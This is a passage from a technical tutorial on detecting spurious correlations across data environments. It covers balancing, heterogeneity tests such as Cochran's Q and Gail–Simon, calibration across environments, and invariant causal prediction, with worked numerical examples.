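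Retraining can do more damage. Suppose hospital A starts to supply 90% of the data in the running example. S now matches the label in 82% of the pooled examples, compared with 75% for C. When the two disagree, S is right more often, so a newly trained model follows S. Its overall accuracy rises from 75% to 82%, but its accuracy in B drops from 75% to 10%. Retraining switches the model from C to S once A's share passes about 81%. A developer who found no correlation for S in the original data and did not check again would see only the rise in overall accuracy.

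### Balancing combinations of features

Someone who accepts that combinations matter might try to balance those too. Schwartz and Stanovsky show the difficulty with a toy dataset for sentiment analysis, the task of telling whether a text is positive or negative:

| | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Training | very good | positive |
| Training | very bad | negative |
| Training | not good | negative |
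| Training | not bad | positive |
| Test | not very good | negative |
| Test | good | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label in training, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still classify every training example correctly by memorising the label of each word pair. But it misclassifies "not very good" as positive because it has learned that "very good" is positive. It also has no basis for classifying "good" alone, which contains no pair.

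The structure is the same as in the running example, with the first word replacing the environment. "Good" goes with a positive label after "very" and a negative one after "not". This reversal is part of what the words mean, so a model that understands negation should use it. In the running example, however, S and the cue combine into a rule that fails elsewhere. Both datasets have features that don't predict the label alone but predict it well together, and the counts don't show which combination will still work elsewhere.

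Balancing the pairs as well would remove both kinds. Schwartz and Stanovsky demonstrate this with the exclusive-or function, XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each input alone is independent of the output, while the pair determines it completely. To balance the pairs, a developer must add every pair again with the opposite label:

| Input | Original label | Label of the added copy |
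|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every input now has both labels equally often, so a model has nothing left to learn. The same happens in any text collection when a developer balances all combinations up to the length of the longest document. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove every spurious correlation and keep enough of the useful ones. They also doubt that developers should look for such a balance, because people rely on default assumptions when a text leaves out context, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy.

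A developer who knows which combination is spurious has an easier task. In the running example, balancing S against the label separately within A and B stops the cue rule from predicting the label, without changing C. But balancing by deletion discards most of the data. Environment A has 900 examples where S matches the label and only 100 where it doesn't, so deleting the surplus leaves 200 of 1,000. B also shrinks to 200, which reduces the full dataset from 2,000 examples to 400.

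### Balanced data with too few examples

The calculations so far assume enough data to identify the best predictor. Modern models often have more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the training data perfectly, and the training procedure determines which one the developer gets. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that such a model can rely on a feature that is independent of the label.

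The setting is linear regression without noise. The core features z determine the label y exactly. The spurious feature s is also a weighted sum of the core features, so it adds no information. Training selects the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the training data, as gradient descent tends to do in linear models.

One of their examples has four core features. The label is z₁ + z₃, and the spurious feature is z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. There are two training examples:

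| Core features | s | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without s, the procedure gives z₁ a weight of 1 and the other features 0, so the sum of the squared weights is 1. With s, it can fit the same data with weights of 2/3 on z₁, −1/3 on z₂ and 1/3 on s. This lowers the sum to 2/3, so the procedure selects this solution.

Since s is 1 in both training examples, it cannot distinguish the labels, but it still receives a weight. Khani and Liang then test on two examples where s is again 1. Their core features are (0, 2, 1, 0), where y is 1, and (0, 2, 0, 1), where y is 0. The model without s predicts 0 for both, and the model with s predicts −1/3 for both. The models' average squared errors are 0.50 and 0.94, so the model with s is worse even though the values of s and y are the same as in training.

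A constant feature is an extreme case because it works much like an intercept, the fixed term that most regressions include anyway. But Khani and Liang prove a more general result for four or more core features and fewer examples than core features. For any values of s and y in which the labels are not simply a multiple of s, they can choose the core features so that removing s lowers the error on one test set and raises it on another, with the same values of s and y throughout. This holds even when the values are perfectly balanced. A developer therefore cannot determine whether removing s will help from any statistic computed from s and y alone.

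The proof uses data constructed to produce the problem, so it does not show how often the problem occurs in practice. Khani and Liang's experiments did not use balanced data. In one, each image showed two handwritten digits, and the model had to name the left one. The two digits matched in 90% of images. With 1,000 labelled examples, hiding the right digit's label from the model raised accuracy on mismatched pairs from 53% to 64% and lowered it on matching pairs from 97% to 95%. The gap between the models with and without that label shrank as the training set grew, which suggests that the effect matters mainly when data are scarce.

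### The same masking in evaluation

Averages can hide a spurious feature in test results as well as in training data. Suppose 85% of a test set comes from A and 15% from B. A model that follows S is right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for one that follows C. But the S model's *worst-group accuracy*, its accuracy in the group where it does worst, is only 10%.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of masking in standard benchmarks. Researchers using these benchmarks train models on some environments, then test them both in those environments (*in-distribution*) and in a different one (*out-of-distribution*). Models that do better in-distribution usually do better out-of-distribution too. Many researchers have taken this pattern, called "accuracy on the line", as a sign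 that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per benchmark, with varied designs and settings, and recorded which out-of-distribution examples each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, searches these examples for a subset of a chosen size that gives the lowest correlation between the models' accuracy on the subset and their in-distribution accuracy. Checking every subset is infeasible, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and improves the weights step by step. The researchers used 60% of the models for this search, 20% to choose settings, and the remaining 20% to compute the final correlations.

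The table gives the largest subsets with a reported correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The last column uses the models' ranks instead of their accuracies, so a few unusual models affect it less.

| Out-of-distribution test set | Subset size | Correlation, full set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any abnormality | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
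| Online comments, toxic or not | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs of objects (VLCS) | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera-trap images | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

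Smaller subsets can show a stronger reversal. For 10,000 of the chest X-rays, the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on those images is −0.99, compared with 0.84 for a random subset of the same size. Almost any improvement in in-distribution accuracy came with lower accuracy on the 10,000 images.

The method chooses examples because they produce a negative correlation, so a negative correlation is less surprising here than in a group defined in advance. Measuring the correlation on new models is a good safeguard because it shows that the result is not merely due to quirks of the models used in the search. The result for chest X-rays also held, though less strongly, when the two sets of models came from different design families. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that the rank correlations do not change their findings, but the rank correlation is positive for hospital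 5 and the sketches, so the evidence there is weak. The evidence is strongest for the X-rays and online comments.

A negative correlation also doesn't prove that a spurious feature is responsible. If some examples have the wrong label, better models will disagree with those labels more often, which also produces a negative correlation. For comparison, Salaudeen and colleagues tested small sets of the examples that models most often got wrong and found correlations mostly near zero. General difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation. Wrong labels could still explain the result in the smaller subsets, but they could hardly account for three quarters of the X-rays.

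OODSelect finds examples but does not identify the features that distinguish them. Medical records helped with this for the X-rays. The label "Pleural Other", a category for conditions of the lining of the lungs, appeared on 68% of the selected images, compared with 61% of the full set. The selected camera-trap pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out tended to show bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. The researchers also had AI models describe how the selected photographs differed, but the descriptions were inconsistent and did not capture how the features related to the labels.

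## Testing one feature at a time

A developer who can name a feature, and who knows which environment each example came from, can test it in five steps:

1. Write a rule that gives the feature's value for every example, such as "the background is mostly sand".
2. Count how often each value occurs with each label, separately in each environment.
3. From each environment's table, estimate how strongly the feature predicts the label, and work out the standard error of that estimate.
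4. Test whether the estimates differ by more than chance would explain.
5. If they do, look at how large the difference is and whether the direction changes.

Medical researchers have long used these statistics to test whether a drug works equally well in men and women, or whether several trials of it agree. Most of the practical advice on using them comes from medicine.

### The calculation for S

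For a two-valued feature and label, the usual estimate is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. It is zero when the feature carries no information, and it changes sign when the relation reverses. If the cells of the table hold a and b examples in the first row and c and d in the second, the log odds ratio is ln(ad/bc), and its standard error is

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

For S in environment A, this gives ln 81 = 4.39, with a standard error of √(1/450 + 1/50 + 1/50 + 1/450) = 0.21. (If a cell is empty, analysts commonly add 0.5 to all four.)

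*Cochran's Q* then measures how far the estimates θₑ lie from their average θ̄, in units of their standard errors:

Q = Σ (θₑ − θ̄)² / SEₑ²

The average gives each estimate a weight of 1/SEₑ², so precise estimates count for more. If the true log odds ratios are equal in all k environments, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With two environments, Q then exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

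| Feature | First environment | Second environment | Standard error of each | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | +4.39 | −4.39 | 0.21 | 869 |
| C | +2.20 | +2.20 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Feature in the Simpson's paradox table | +1.02 | +1.02 | 0.39 | 0 |

The test flags S but not the other two features. Their Q is exactly zero only because the invented counts contain no sampling noise. In real samples from two environments, a sound feature would have an average Q of about 1.

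With two environments, Q is the square of a simpler statistic, the difference between the two estimates divided by √(SE₁² + SE₂²). Altman and Bland (2003) compare this statistic with a normal distribution in *Interaction revisited*. For S, it is 8.79/0.298 = 29.5, whose square is 869.

They also warn against concluding that an effect differs between two groups because it is significant in one and not in the other. In trials of hormone replacement therapy, the treatment reduced the risk of fractures by 33% in younger women (P = 0.03) and by 12% in older women (P = 0.22). The reduction was significant only in younger women, but the difference between the two groups was not significant (z = −1.24, P = 0.2). The same mistake is easy to make with features, because the relation between a feature and the label can be as strong in a small environment as elsewhere and still not reach significance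 there.

The method needs independent estimates, so an analyst cannot use it to compare one environment with the pooled data that contain it. The standard errors also assume independent examples. Ten X-rays of one patient count as ten examples in the formula but carry much less information than X-rays of ten patients.

In very large datasets, by contrast, a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant. If a feature agrees with the label in 75.0% of a million examples and in 75.2% of another million, Q is about 10.7 and P is about 0.001, although hardly anyone would call the feature unstable. The popular measure I², explained in *Measuring inconsistency in meta-analyses* (Higgins, Thompson and colleagues, 2003), doesn't help much here. It estimates the share of the variation between estimates that goes beyond chance, (Q − k + 1)/Q, which is 91% in this case and 99.9% for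 S. A developer should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would matter and look at the estimates themselves.

### The same test as a regression

Analysts often run this comparison as a logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of label 1:

log odds(Y = 1) = b₀ + b₁S + b₂E + b₃(S × E)

E is 0 in environment A and 1 in B. The log odds ratio of S is b₁ in A and b₁ + b₃ in B, so the *interaction term* b₃ is the difference between the two. In the running example, b₃ is −8.79 with a standard error of 0.298, the same as before. If the only difference is that one environment has more positive labels, b₂ accounts for it and b₃ stays at zero.

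The regression also handles features with many values, such as brightness, and can hold other inputs fixed. With k environments it needs k − 1 interaction terms, and a likelihood-ratio test checks them together by comparing how well the model fits with and without them. For S, this statistic is 1,472 instead of 869. The two tests nearly agree for modest effects in large samples and differ more for effects as extreme as this one, but both lead to the same conclusion about S. The likelihood-ratio statistic also equals the 0.531 bits of concept shift multiplied by 2 ln 2 and by the 2,000 examples, so the two are the same quantity in different units.

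### Testing for a change of direction

A large Q shows that the relation differs between environments, but its direction may still be the same. For example, a feature that is strongly helpful in one hospital and mildly helpful in another can have a large Q. In 1985, Gail and Simon devised a test for a change of sign. It adds up (θₑ/SEₑ)² separately for the positive and negative estimates and uses the smaller sum as its statistic. This statistic is large only if there is good evidence that the relation is positive in some environments and negative in others.

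*Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon* (Held) provides code for the p-value and an example with four patient groups. The treatment effects are +0.163, −0.114, −0.047 and −0.151, with standard errors between 0.05 and 0.08. Cochran's Q is 11.4 on three degrees of freedom (P = 0.01), so the effects seem to differ. The Gail–Simon statistic is 4.28, which comes entirely from the one positive group, and its p-value is 0.09. The evidence that the treatment works in opposite directions in different groups is therefore weaker than the evidence that its effect varies.

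With two environments, the test reaches the 5% level when the two estimates are on opposite sides of zero, each at least 1.645 standard errors away. The estimates for S are about 21 standard errors from zero. Sometimes the designer knows which direction to expect, as with the word "amazing", which should go with praise in every collection of reviews. For such cases, SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, a statistics software manual, describes one-sided versions that test only for effects in the unexpected direction.

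A reversal is a strong reason to investigate a feature, but it doesn't prove that the feature is spurious. Some features legitimately change meaning with context, as "good" does after "not".

### Choosing the measure before looking

For smaller differences, the test result can depend on the measure of association. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (White and Elbourne, 2005) describes a British trial of ultrasound scans for infants with suspected hip problems. Among infants with strongly suspected problems, 97% of those not scanned and 68% of those scanned received treatment. Among infants with moderately suspected problems, the figures were 32% and 28%. The risk ratios, 0.71 and 0.86, do not differ significantly (P = 0.14), but the odds ratios, 0.08 and 0.81, and the risk differences do (both P < 0.001).

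Each test checks whether a different measure is equal across groups. If the scan had the same risk ratio in both groups, it would have reduced treatment in the moderate group from 32% to 23%. If it had the same odds ratio, it would have reduced treatment to 3.5%. White and Elbourne recommend choosing, before seeing the data, the measure most likely to be equal across groups if nothing is wrong. The choice does not affect the conclusion about S, because its direction changes on every measure.

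*Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (Kowall, Stang and Rathmann, 2025) cites two medical reporting guidelines that recommend giving absolute and relative effects together. Reporting both is sensible for features too, because readers can then see whether a conclusion depends on the scale.

### The label given the feature, or the feature given the label

Many developers would compare P(Y = 1 | feature) across environments, because that is what a classifier predicts. This comparison raises false alarms when label frequencies change. Suppose C keeps its relation to the label, being 1 in 75% of examples with label 1 and in 25% of those with label 0. When the labels are balanced, P(Y = 1 | C = 1) is 0.75. When 80% of labels are positive, it is

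(0.8 × 0.75) / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.92

With 1,000 examples in each environment, a test of 0.75 against 0.92 gives a z of about 8, which would wrongly flag the core feature as spurious. The odds ratio stays at 9 because a change in label frequencies alone does not affect it.

Comparing P(feature | Y) avoids this false alarm but can raise another. Suppose C causes the label, as smoking causes lung cancer, and a new environment has more smokers. A smoker's risk has not changed, but a larger share of cancer patients are smokers, so P(C | Y) changes.

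| | Share with label 1 when the feature is 1 | Share with the feature at 1 when the label is 1 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, balanced data | 75% | 75% | 9 |
| C, 80% of labels positive, C depends on the label | 92% | 75% | 9 |
| C, feature present in 80%, label depends on C | 75% | 92% | 9 |
| S in environment A | 90% | 90% | 81 |
| S in environment B | 10% | 10% | 1/81 |

If the feature helps cause the label and the causes vary in frequency, a designer should compare the distribution of the label given the feature. If the feature is a result of the label, as a symptom is of a disease, and the label varies in frequency, the designer should compare the distribution of the feature given the label. For two-valued features, the odds ratio works in both cases, which is a good reason to choose it in advance.

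*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) sets out the same two comparisons as principles for training models. Under the first, which underlies Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the average label given the model's output must be the same in every environment. Under the second, which the paper calls MRI, the average output given the label must be the same. S satisfies neither principle, while C satisfies both when the environments have the same label balance.

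The practical version of MRI requires only that the average product of output and label be the same in every environment. If the output is the feature itself, and both the feature and the label take the values −1 and 1, this average is twice the agreement rate minus one. It is +0.8 for S in A, −0.8 for S in B, and +0.5 for C in both. The practical version therefore has the same weakness as the agreement rate, which can change with the label frequencies even when the feature is equally common within each class. For example, a feature present in 90% of positive examples and 40% of negative ones agrees with the label 75% of the time when labels are balanced and 84% of the time when 80% are positive. For this reason, Huh and Baidya require label frequencies and the distribution of the core features to be constant across environments.

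One experiment compared the two principles, IRM and MRI, on images made of two overlaid wave patterns, a coarse one and a fine one. The label depended on an angle, which the coarse pattern matched 75% of the time in every environment. The fine pattern matched it 100% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and was random in the test. Ordinary training classified 50% of test images correctly. The practical version of IRM reached 52% or 77%, depending on the optimisation method, and MRI reached 85% or 86%. A model trained without the spurious correlation also reached 86%. On Colored MNIST, the best results were 66% for IRM and 65% for MRI. Neither improved much on ordinary training for the camera-trap images of Beery and colleagues, where the environments barely overlap. In both artificial datasets, the spurious feature correlated with the label in the same direction in both training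 environments, so the experiments did not test a feature like S, whose correlations cancel out.

### Calibration in every environment

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder et al., 2021) uses the comparison of labels given outputs to test a whole classifier. A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the outcomes, so that 90% of the patients to whom it assigns a 0.9 probability of illness are ill. Suppose 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The classifier may be calibrated on average, but whatever led it to predict 0.9 has a different relationship to illness in each hospital.

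They define a spurious correlation as a dependence between the label and the environment that remains once the classifier's output is known. A classifier that is calibrated in every environment has no such dependence. Conversely, if the average label for each output is the same in every environment, the outputs can be remapped to make the classifier calibrated in every environment without raising its squared error.

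In the running example, a classifier that learned in A to answer 0.9 when S = 1 is badly miscalibrated in B, where the correct figure is 0.1. A classifier trained on the pooled data with S as its only input answers 0.5 every time, which is calibrated in both environments. It deserves to pass the test because it ignores S, but this doesn't show that S is safe to use in other models. The rule that follows S in A and reverses it in B is a worse case. When it answers 0.9, the label is 1 in 90% of cases in both environments, so it passes the test but still fails in a new environment where S is random.

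Wald and colleagues' proofs exclude such rules by considering only linear models. They assume normally distributed features, and environments that vary enough not to fall into a special pattern. For a yes-or-no label, any linear classifier calibrated in more than twice as many environments as there are spurious features must give those features zero weight, so the guarantee requires at least three environments even for one spurious feature. The proofs also assume that the environment has no direct effect on the label. If it does, differences in label frequencies can again cause a false alarm. For example, a classifier that correctly uses only C, and answers 0.75 when C = 1, is miscalibrated in an environment where the true probability is 0.92.

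The experimental evidence is encouraging. Across 300 models trained on Colored MNIST, the average calibration error in the training environments had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the new environment. On satellite images, Wald and colleagues measured accuracy in the worst unseen region:

- The original model, from ordinary training, was right 33% of the time.
- Recalibrating it on pooled data left this at 33%.
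- Recalibrating it for the worst training environment raised it to 37%.
- Retraining its top layers with a penalty for miscalibration in each environment raised it to 44%.

On tissue slides from an unseen hospital, the penalty raised accuracy from 67% to 76%. But pooled recalibration did as well on these slides as recalibration for the worst environment (both 71%), so part of the gain may have little to do with comparing environments. The original model's accuracy also had a standard deviation of 14 points over four training runs.

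### Missed features and false alarms

S is easy to detect because its reversal is extreme. Suppose a feature agrees with the label 60% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other, and the analyst has 50 examples from each. Testing the difference in agreement rates, which is fair here if the labels are balanced, gives

z = (0.60 − 0.40) / √(0.24/50 + 0.24/50) = 2.04

The z statistic is just above the 5% threshold of 1.96. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 39 percentage points, so the data are consistent with both a trivial change and a very large one. If the true rates are 60% and 40%, z would fall below the threshold in almost half of samples. The Gail–Simon test would detect the change of direction in only about 18% of samples, because it requires convincing evidence from both environments.

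A feature that passes the test may still be unstable. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that trials are rarely large enough to detect differences between subgroups, so the results can give a false sense of consistency. *Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses of Genome-Wide Association Investigations* reports that geneticists who compare datasets typically use a 10% significance threshold for Cochran's Q, and it calls the test grossly underpowered when there are few studies.

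A looser threshold makes the opposite error, flagging a sound feature, more common. If a developer tests 1,000 sound features at the 5% level, about 50 will fail by chance. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests. A feature is then flagged only if P < 0.00005, which corresponds to a z of about 4.06, and the chance of flagging even one sound feature is at most 5%. The correction also makes the test less sensitive. With 50 examples per environment, the chance of detecting a change from 60% to 40% falls from 53% to 2%. The table gives the approximate number of examples needed from each of two environments to detect a change 80% of the time.

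| Agreement rates | Testing one feature | Testing 1,000 features with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 21 | 63 |
| 60% and 40% | 95 | 290 |
| 55% and 45% | 390 | 1,190 |
| 52% and 48% | 2,450 | 7,480 |

The first row matches the features that Phua planted in his artificial data. An analyst who knew where the boundary was could usually detect one of these features with about 20 examples from each half.

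The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure is less strict because it tolerates some false alarms. It limits the expected share of sound features among those it flags, here to 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05k/1,000, and flags the first k features. If 80 features are flagged, the cut-off is 0.004, or a z of about 2.9. Ravuru and Srivastava use this procedure in their correlation screen for text, and also require a pattern to occur a minimum number of times before they flag it. A developer can apply both precautions to comparisons between environments.

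Their screen also repeats each test on held-out data. Of 50 false alarms at the 5% level, only two or three would pass a second test at that level. But splitting a small sample makes real effects much harder to detect. With 25 examples per environment in each half, a feature with agreement rates of 60% and 40% has only about a 9% chance of passing both tests. For a short list of candidates, it is probably better to use all the data in a single test. A second test is worthwhile when there are thousands of candidates and the dataset is large.

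### Testing a trained model's sensitivity

All of these tests except calibration examine the data. *From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained model and tests which of its features are spurious. The method requires labelled environments and running the model, but not retraining it.

The analyst picks one environment as the reference. In each other environment e, the analyst replaces the value of feature j in every example with a random value of that feature from the reference, and records how much the model's output moves on average:

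CSRⱼ(e) = average of |f(x with feature j replaced) − f(x)|

The score is the variance of these averages over the environments, divided by the square of their mean:

NSRⱼ = Var[CSRⱼ(e)] / (Mean[CSRⱼ(e)])²

A score of zero means the model is equally sensitive to the replacement in every environment. With only two environments, there is just one average besides the reference, so the variance is zero for every feature. The method therefore needs at least three environments.

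Vlontzos and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, core features score exactly zero and spurious ones score above zero. The proof assumes that the core features have the same distribution and the same relation to the outcome in every environment, that the average value of each spurious feature shifts, and that the environments lie at unequal distances from the reference. In a linear model, the feature's weight cancels from the ratio, so the score depends only on how the feature's own distribution shifts. The score doesn't use the labels or measure how heavily the model relies on the feature.

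The method can't detect S because S is 1 in half of the examples in both A and B, so replacing it changes its value half of the time in each. Adding more environments with the same frequency would not help. A model that follows S in A and reverses it in B would also score zero, because its output flips equally often in both. A core feature, however, can score above zero if it is more common in some environments than in others. The proof assumes data in which the slope between each spurious feature and the outcome is the same in every environment and only the feature's level changes. An interaction test would therefore miss the features that this method finds.

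On artificial data that fit the assumptions, with at least five environments and shifts at least as large as the ordinary variation within each, the method separated spurious features from core ones perfectly. Its AUROC, the chance that a random spurious feature scores above a random core one, was 1.000 in all 30 repetitions. But with three environments at shifts of 0, 1 and −1, with the two nonzero shifts equally far from the reference, the AUROC was 0.58, close to guessing. Changing the last shift to −0.4 restored it to 1.000. When shifts are small, the method's score is roughly proportional to their fourth power, so halving them divides the score by about 16.

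The results on real data are much weaker. Vlontzos and colleagues divided two years of bicycle-hire records into five environments by month and used earlier research to list eight of the twelve features as causal. Of the seven features that the method ranked as most likely causal, 75% were on that list. A random ranking would average 67%, because two thirds of the features are on the list. The best AUROC was 0.69 for the bicycle data and 0.63 for a second dataset, on wine. Vlontzos and colleagues also report that a significance test classified ten of the twelve bicycle features correctly and made four errors, but these figures are inconsistent. Temperature is on their causal list, but its average differs between the environments by 6 to 9 °C, which violates the assumption that causal features keep the same distribution.

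## Testing several features together, and what the environments must vary

Testing one feature at a time can flag a feature that a good model needs. Eisenstein gives the example of a small grammar that generates restaurant reviews. Each review consists of a dish, a link such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective such as "delicious" or "disappointing". A positive review has the form "was delicious" with probability β₊ and "wasn't disappointing" otherwise. A negative review has the form "was disappointing" with probability β₋ and "wasn't delicious" otherwise.

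How informative each word is by itself depends on how often reviewers use negation. If β₊ = β₋, "wasn't" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, so it doesn't help predict the sentiment. If β₊ = 1 − β₋, the same is true of "delicious". When both probabilities are one half, neither word is informative by itself, even though swapping either one for its opposite reverses the sentiment.

Suppose a developer has two collections of 1,000 reviews, each half positive and half negative. In the first, 10% of the reviews of each kind contain a negated link. In the second, perhaps written to test negation, 90% of each kind do. "Delicious", standing for any positive adjective, then occurs in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones in the first collection, and in 10% of positive reviews and 90% of negative ones in the second. These are the counts of S in the running example, so Cochran's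 Q is again 869.

The word "pizza" can produce the same table as "delicious". In Eisenstein's grammar, the share of pizza reviews that are positive is (1 + α)/2, where α measures how much the reviewers prefer pizza to sushi. If α is 0.8 in the first collection and −0.8 in the second, the shares are 90% and 10%. The two words then have identical tables, so a test that uses only one word and the label cannot distinguish them.

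Eisenstein concludes that developers need domain knowledge to decide which correlations threaten a model. Words and constructions can easily change in frequency from one domain to another, but they rarely change in meaning. For example, we can easily imagine critics who dislike pizza, but not critics who use "delicious" as an insult. Partial knowledge can be enough, such as knowing that changing the actors' names should not change the sentiment of a film review.

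Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to distinguish kinds of spurious features. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an example's label would change if we replaced the feature with something else that fits the context. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example without a given label would produce that label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so it is *irrelevant*. The word "not" often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence.

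The two kinds of feature need different treatment. Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance. Testing whether a model relies too much on such a feature is also harder, because changing the label while keeping the feature means changing other words. They tested a language model on sentence pairs that share most of their words although the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The model was right on 94% of such pairs from an ordinary collection, but only 56% from a challenge set that also contained unfamiliar grammar, so word overlap alone can't explain the lower score.

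### Testing sets of features

We can reply to this objection by testing whether several features *together* have a stable relation to the label. The table shows the results of this test for every combination of words in the two review collections. The last column gives the accuracy of the best single rule for the pooled reviews.

| Features known | Same relation to the label in both collections? | Accuracy |
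|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 50% |
| Link | Yes | 50% |
| Adjective | No | 50% |
| Dish | No | 50% |
| Link and adjective | Yes | 100% |
| Link and dish | No | 82% |
| Adjective and dish | No | 50% |
| All three | Yes | 100% |

The adjective fails when tested alone but passes when tested with the link, since "wasn't delicious" is negative in both collections. The dish passes only when tested with both other words, and it adds nothing to them because they already determine the label. The two columns together distinguish "pizza" from "delicious".

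Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure called *invariant causal prediction*:

1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, test whether the label's distribution given those features is the same in every environment.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Output only the features that appear in all of the kept subsets.

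Suppose some set T* has the same relation to the label in every environment, and each test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5% of the time. Then, with probability at least 95%, the procedure outputs no feature from outside T*. This is because the test keeps T* at least 95% of the time, and whenever it does, the features common to all kept subsets must belong to T*. The number of subsets doesn't matter, so no Bonferroni correction is necessary.

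The guarantee also has a causal reading. If the environments differ through changes to the features, nothing changes the label's own mechanism, and no hidden factor influences both the features and the label, then the direct causes of the label form such a set. Peters and colleagues checked the error rate in 100 simulated settings with 1,000 datasets each. Their procedure kept false selections at or below about 5%, while every competing method reached 40% or more in some setting. It was the best method for finding the complete set of causes in 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, an older method that ignores the environment labels.

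### Why the output is often empty

In the running example, the procedure returns no features, because the two subsets the test keeps, the empty set and {C}, have none in common. The test keeps the empty set because 50% of examples have label 1 in both A and B. It keeps {C} because, when C = 1, 75% have label 1 in both environments. It rejects {S} because, when S = 1, 90% have label 1 in A but only 10% in B. It also rejects {C, S}, because the shares are 96% and 25% when both features are 1.

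The list of kept subsets is more informative than the output. T* is on that list with a probability of at least 95%, so any feature that appears in none of the kept subsets, such as S, is outside T* with the same confidence. This holds if T* exists and the developer has measured all of its features.

To get C as the output, the developer needs an environment where C is more common or less common than in the others. Suppose C causes the label, and a third hospital has C = 1 in 80% of its examples. The share of label 1 there is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%. With 1,000 examples, this is clearly different from 50%, so the test rejects the empty set and {C} is the only subset left. Peters and colleagues prove that adding environments can enlarge but never shrink the set of features the procedure could identify with unlimited data. With a single environment, that set is always empty.

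Whether {S} is rejected also depends on the test. Peters and colleagues propose two tests for linear models. The slower one fits a regression on all the other environments and checks its predictions in the one left out. When the label is regressed on S in B, the regression predicts 0.1 for S = 1. Its average squared error rises from 0.09 in B to 0.73 in A, so this test rejects {S}. The faster one fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its errors between environments. The pooled slope of S is zero, so the regression predicts 0.5 for every example. The errors have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25 in both A and B, so this test does not reject {S}. The slower test, or one that fits each environment separately, is therefore better for detecting features whose effects cancel out across environments.

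An input that reveals the environment causes trouble for any version of the test. The general form of the hypothesis compares the label's distribution only at feature values that occur in both environments. If one input identifies the environment perfectly, S and that input never take the same pair of values in A and B, so there is nothing to compare and the test keeps the pair.

### The cost of testing every subset

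A dataset with 20 features has about a million subsets, and one with 40 has about 1.1 trillion. Peters and colleagues suggest testing small subsets first and stopping as soon as the kept subsets have no feature in common, since the output must then be empty. A developer willing to assume that at most three features matter can limit the search in the 40-feature dataset to 10,701 subsets.

They also suggest first discarding features that have no weight in a pooled regression. This works if the regression retains every feature in T*, but the guarantee drops from 95% to 90%. It can fail on data like the review collections. In the pooled reviews, neither the link nor the adjective correlates with the sentiment, so a linear regression gives both a weight of zero and the first step would discard the only two words that matter.

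*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of features has the same non-zero regression weights in two environments, even when the models are linear and every covariance is known exactly. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of features. This is a worst-case result, and many real datasets may be easier.

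### Penalising unstable features

Fan and colleagues replace the separate tests with a single optimisation. Their *environment invariant linear least squares* (EILLS) chooses the weights β of a linear model by minimising

Σₑ Eₑ[(y − β·x)²] + γ Σⱼ 1{βⱼ ≠ 0} Σₑ (Eₑ[(y − β·x)xⱼ])²

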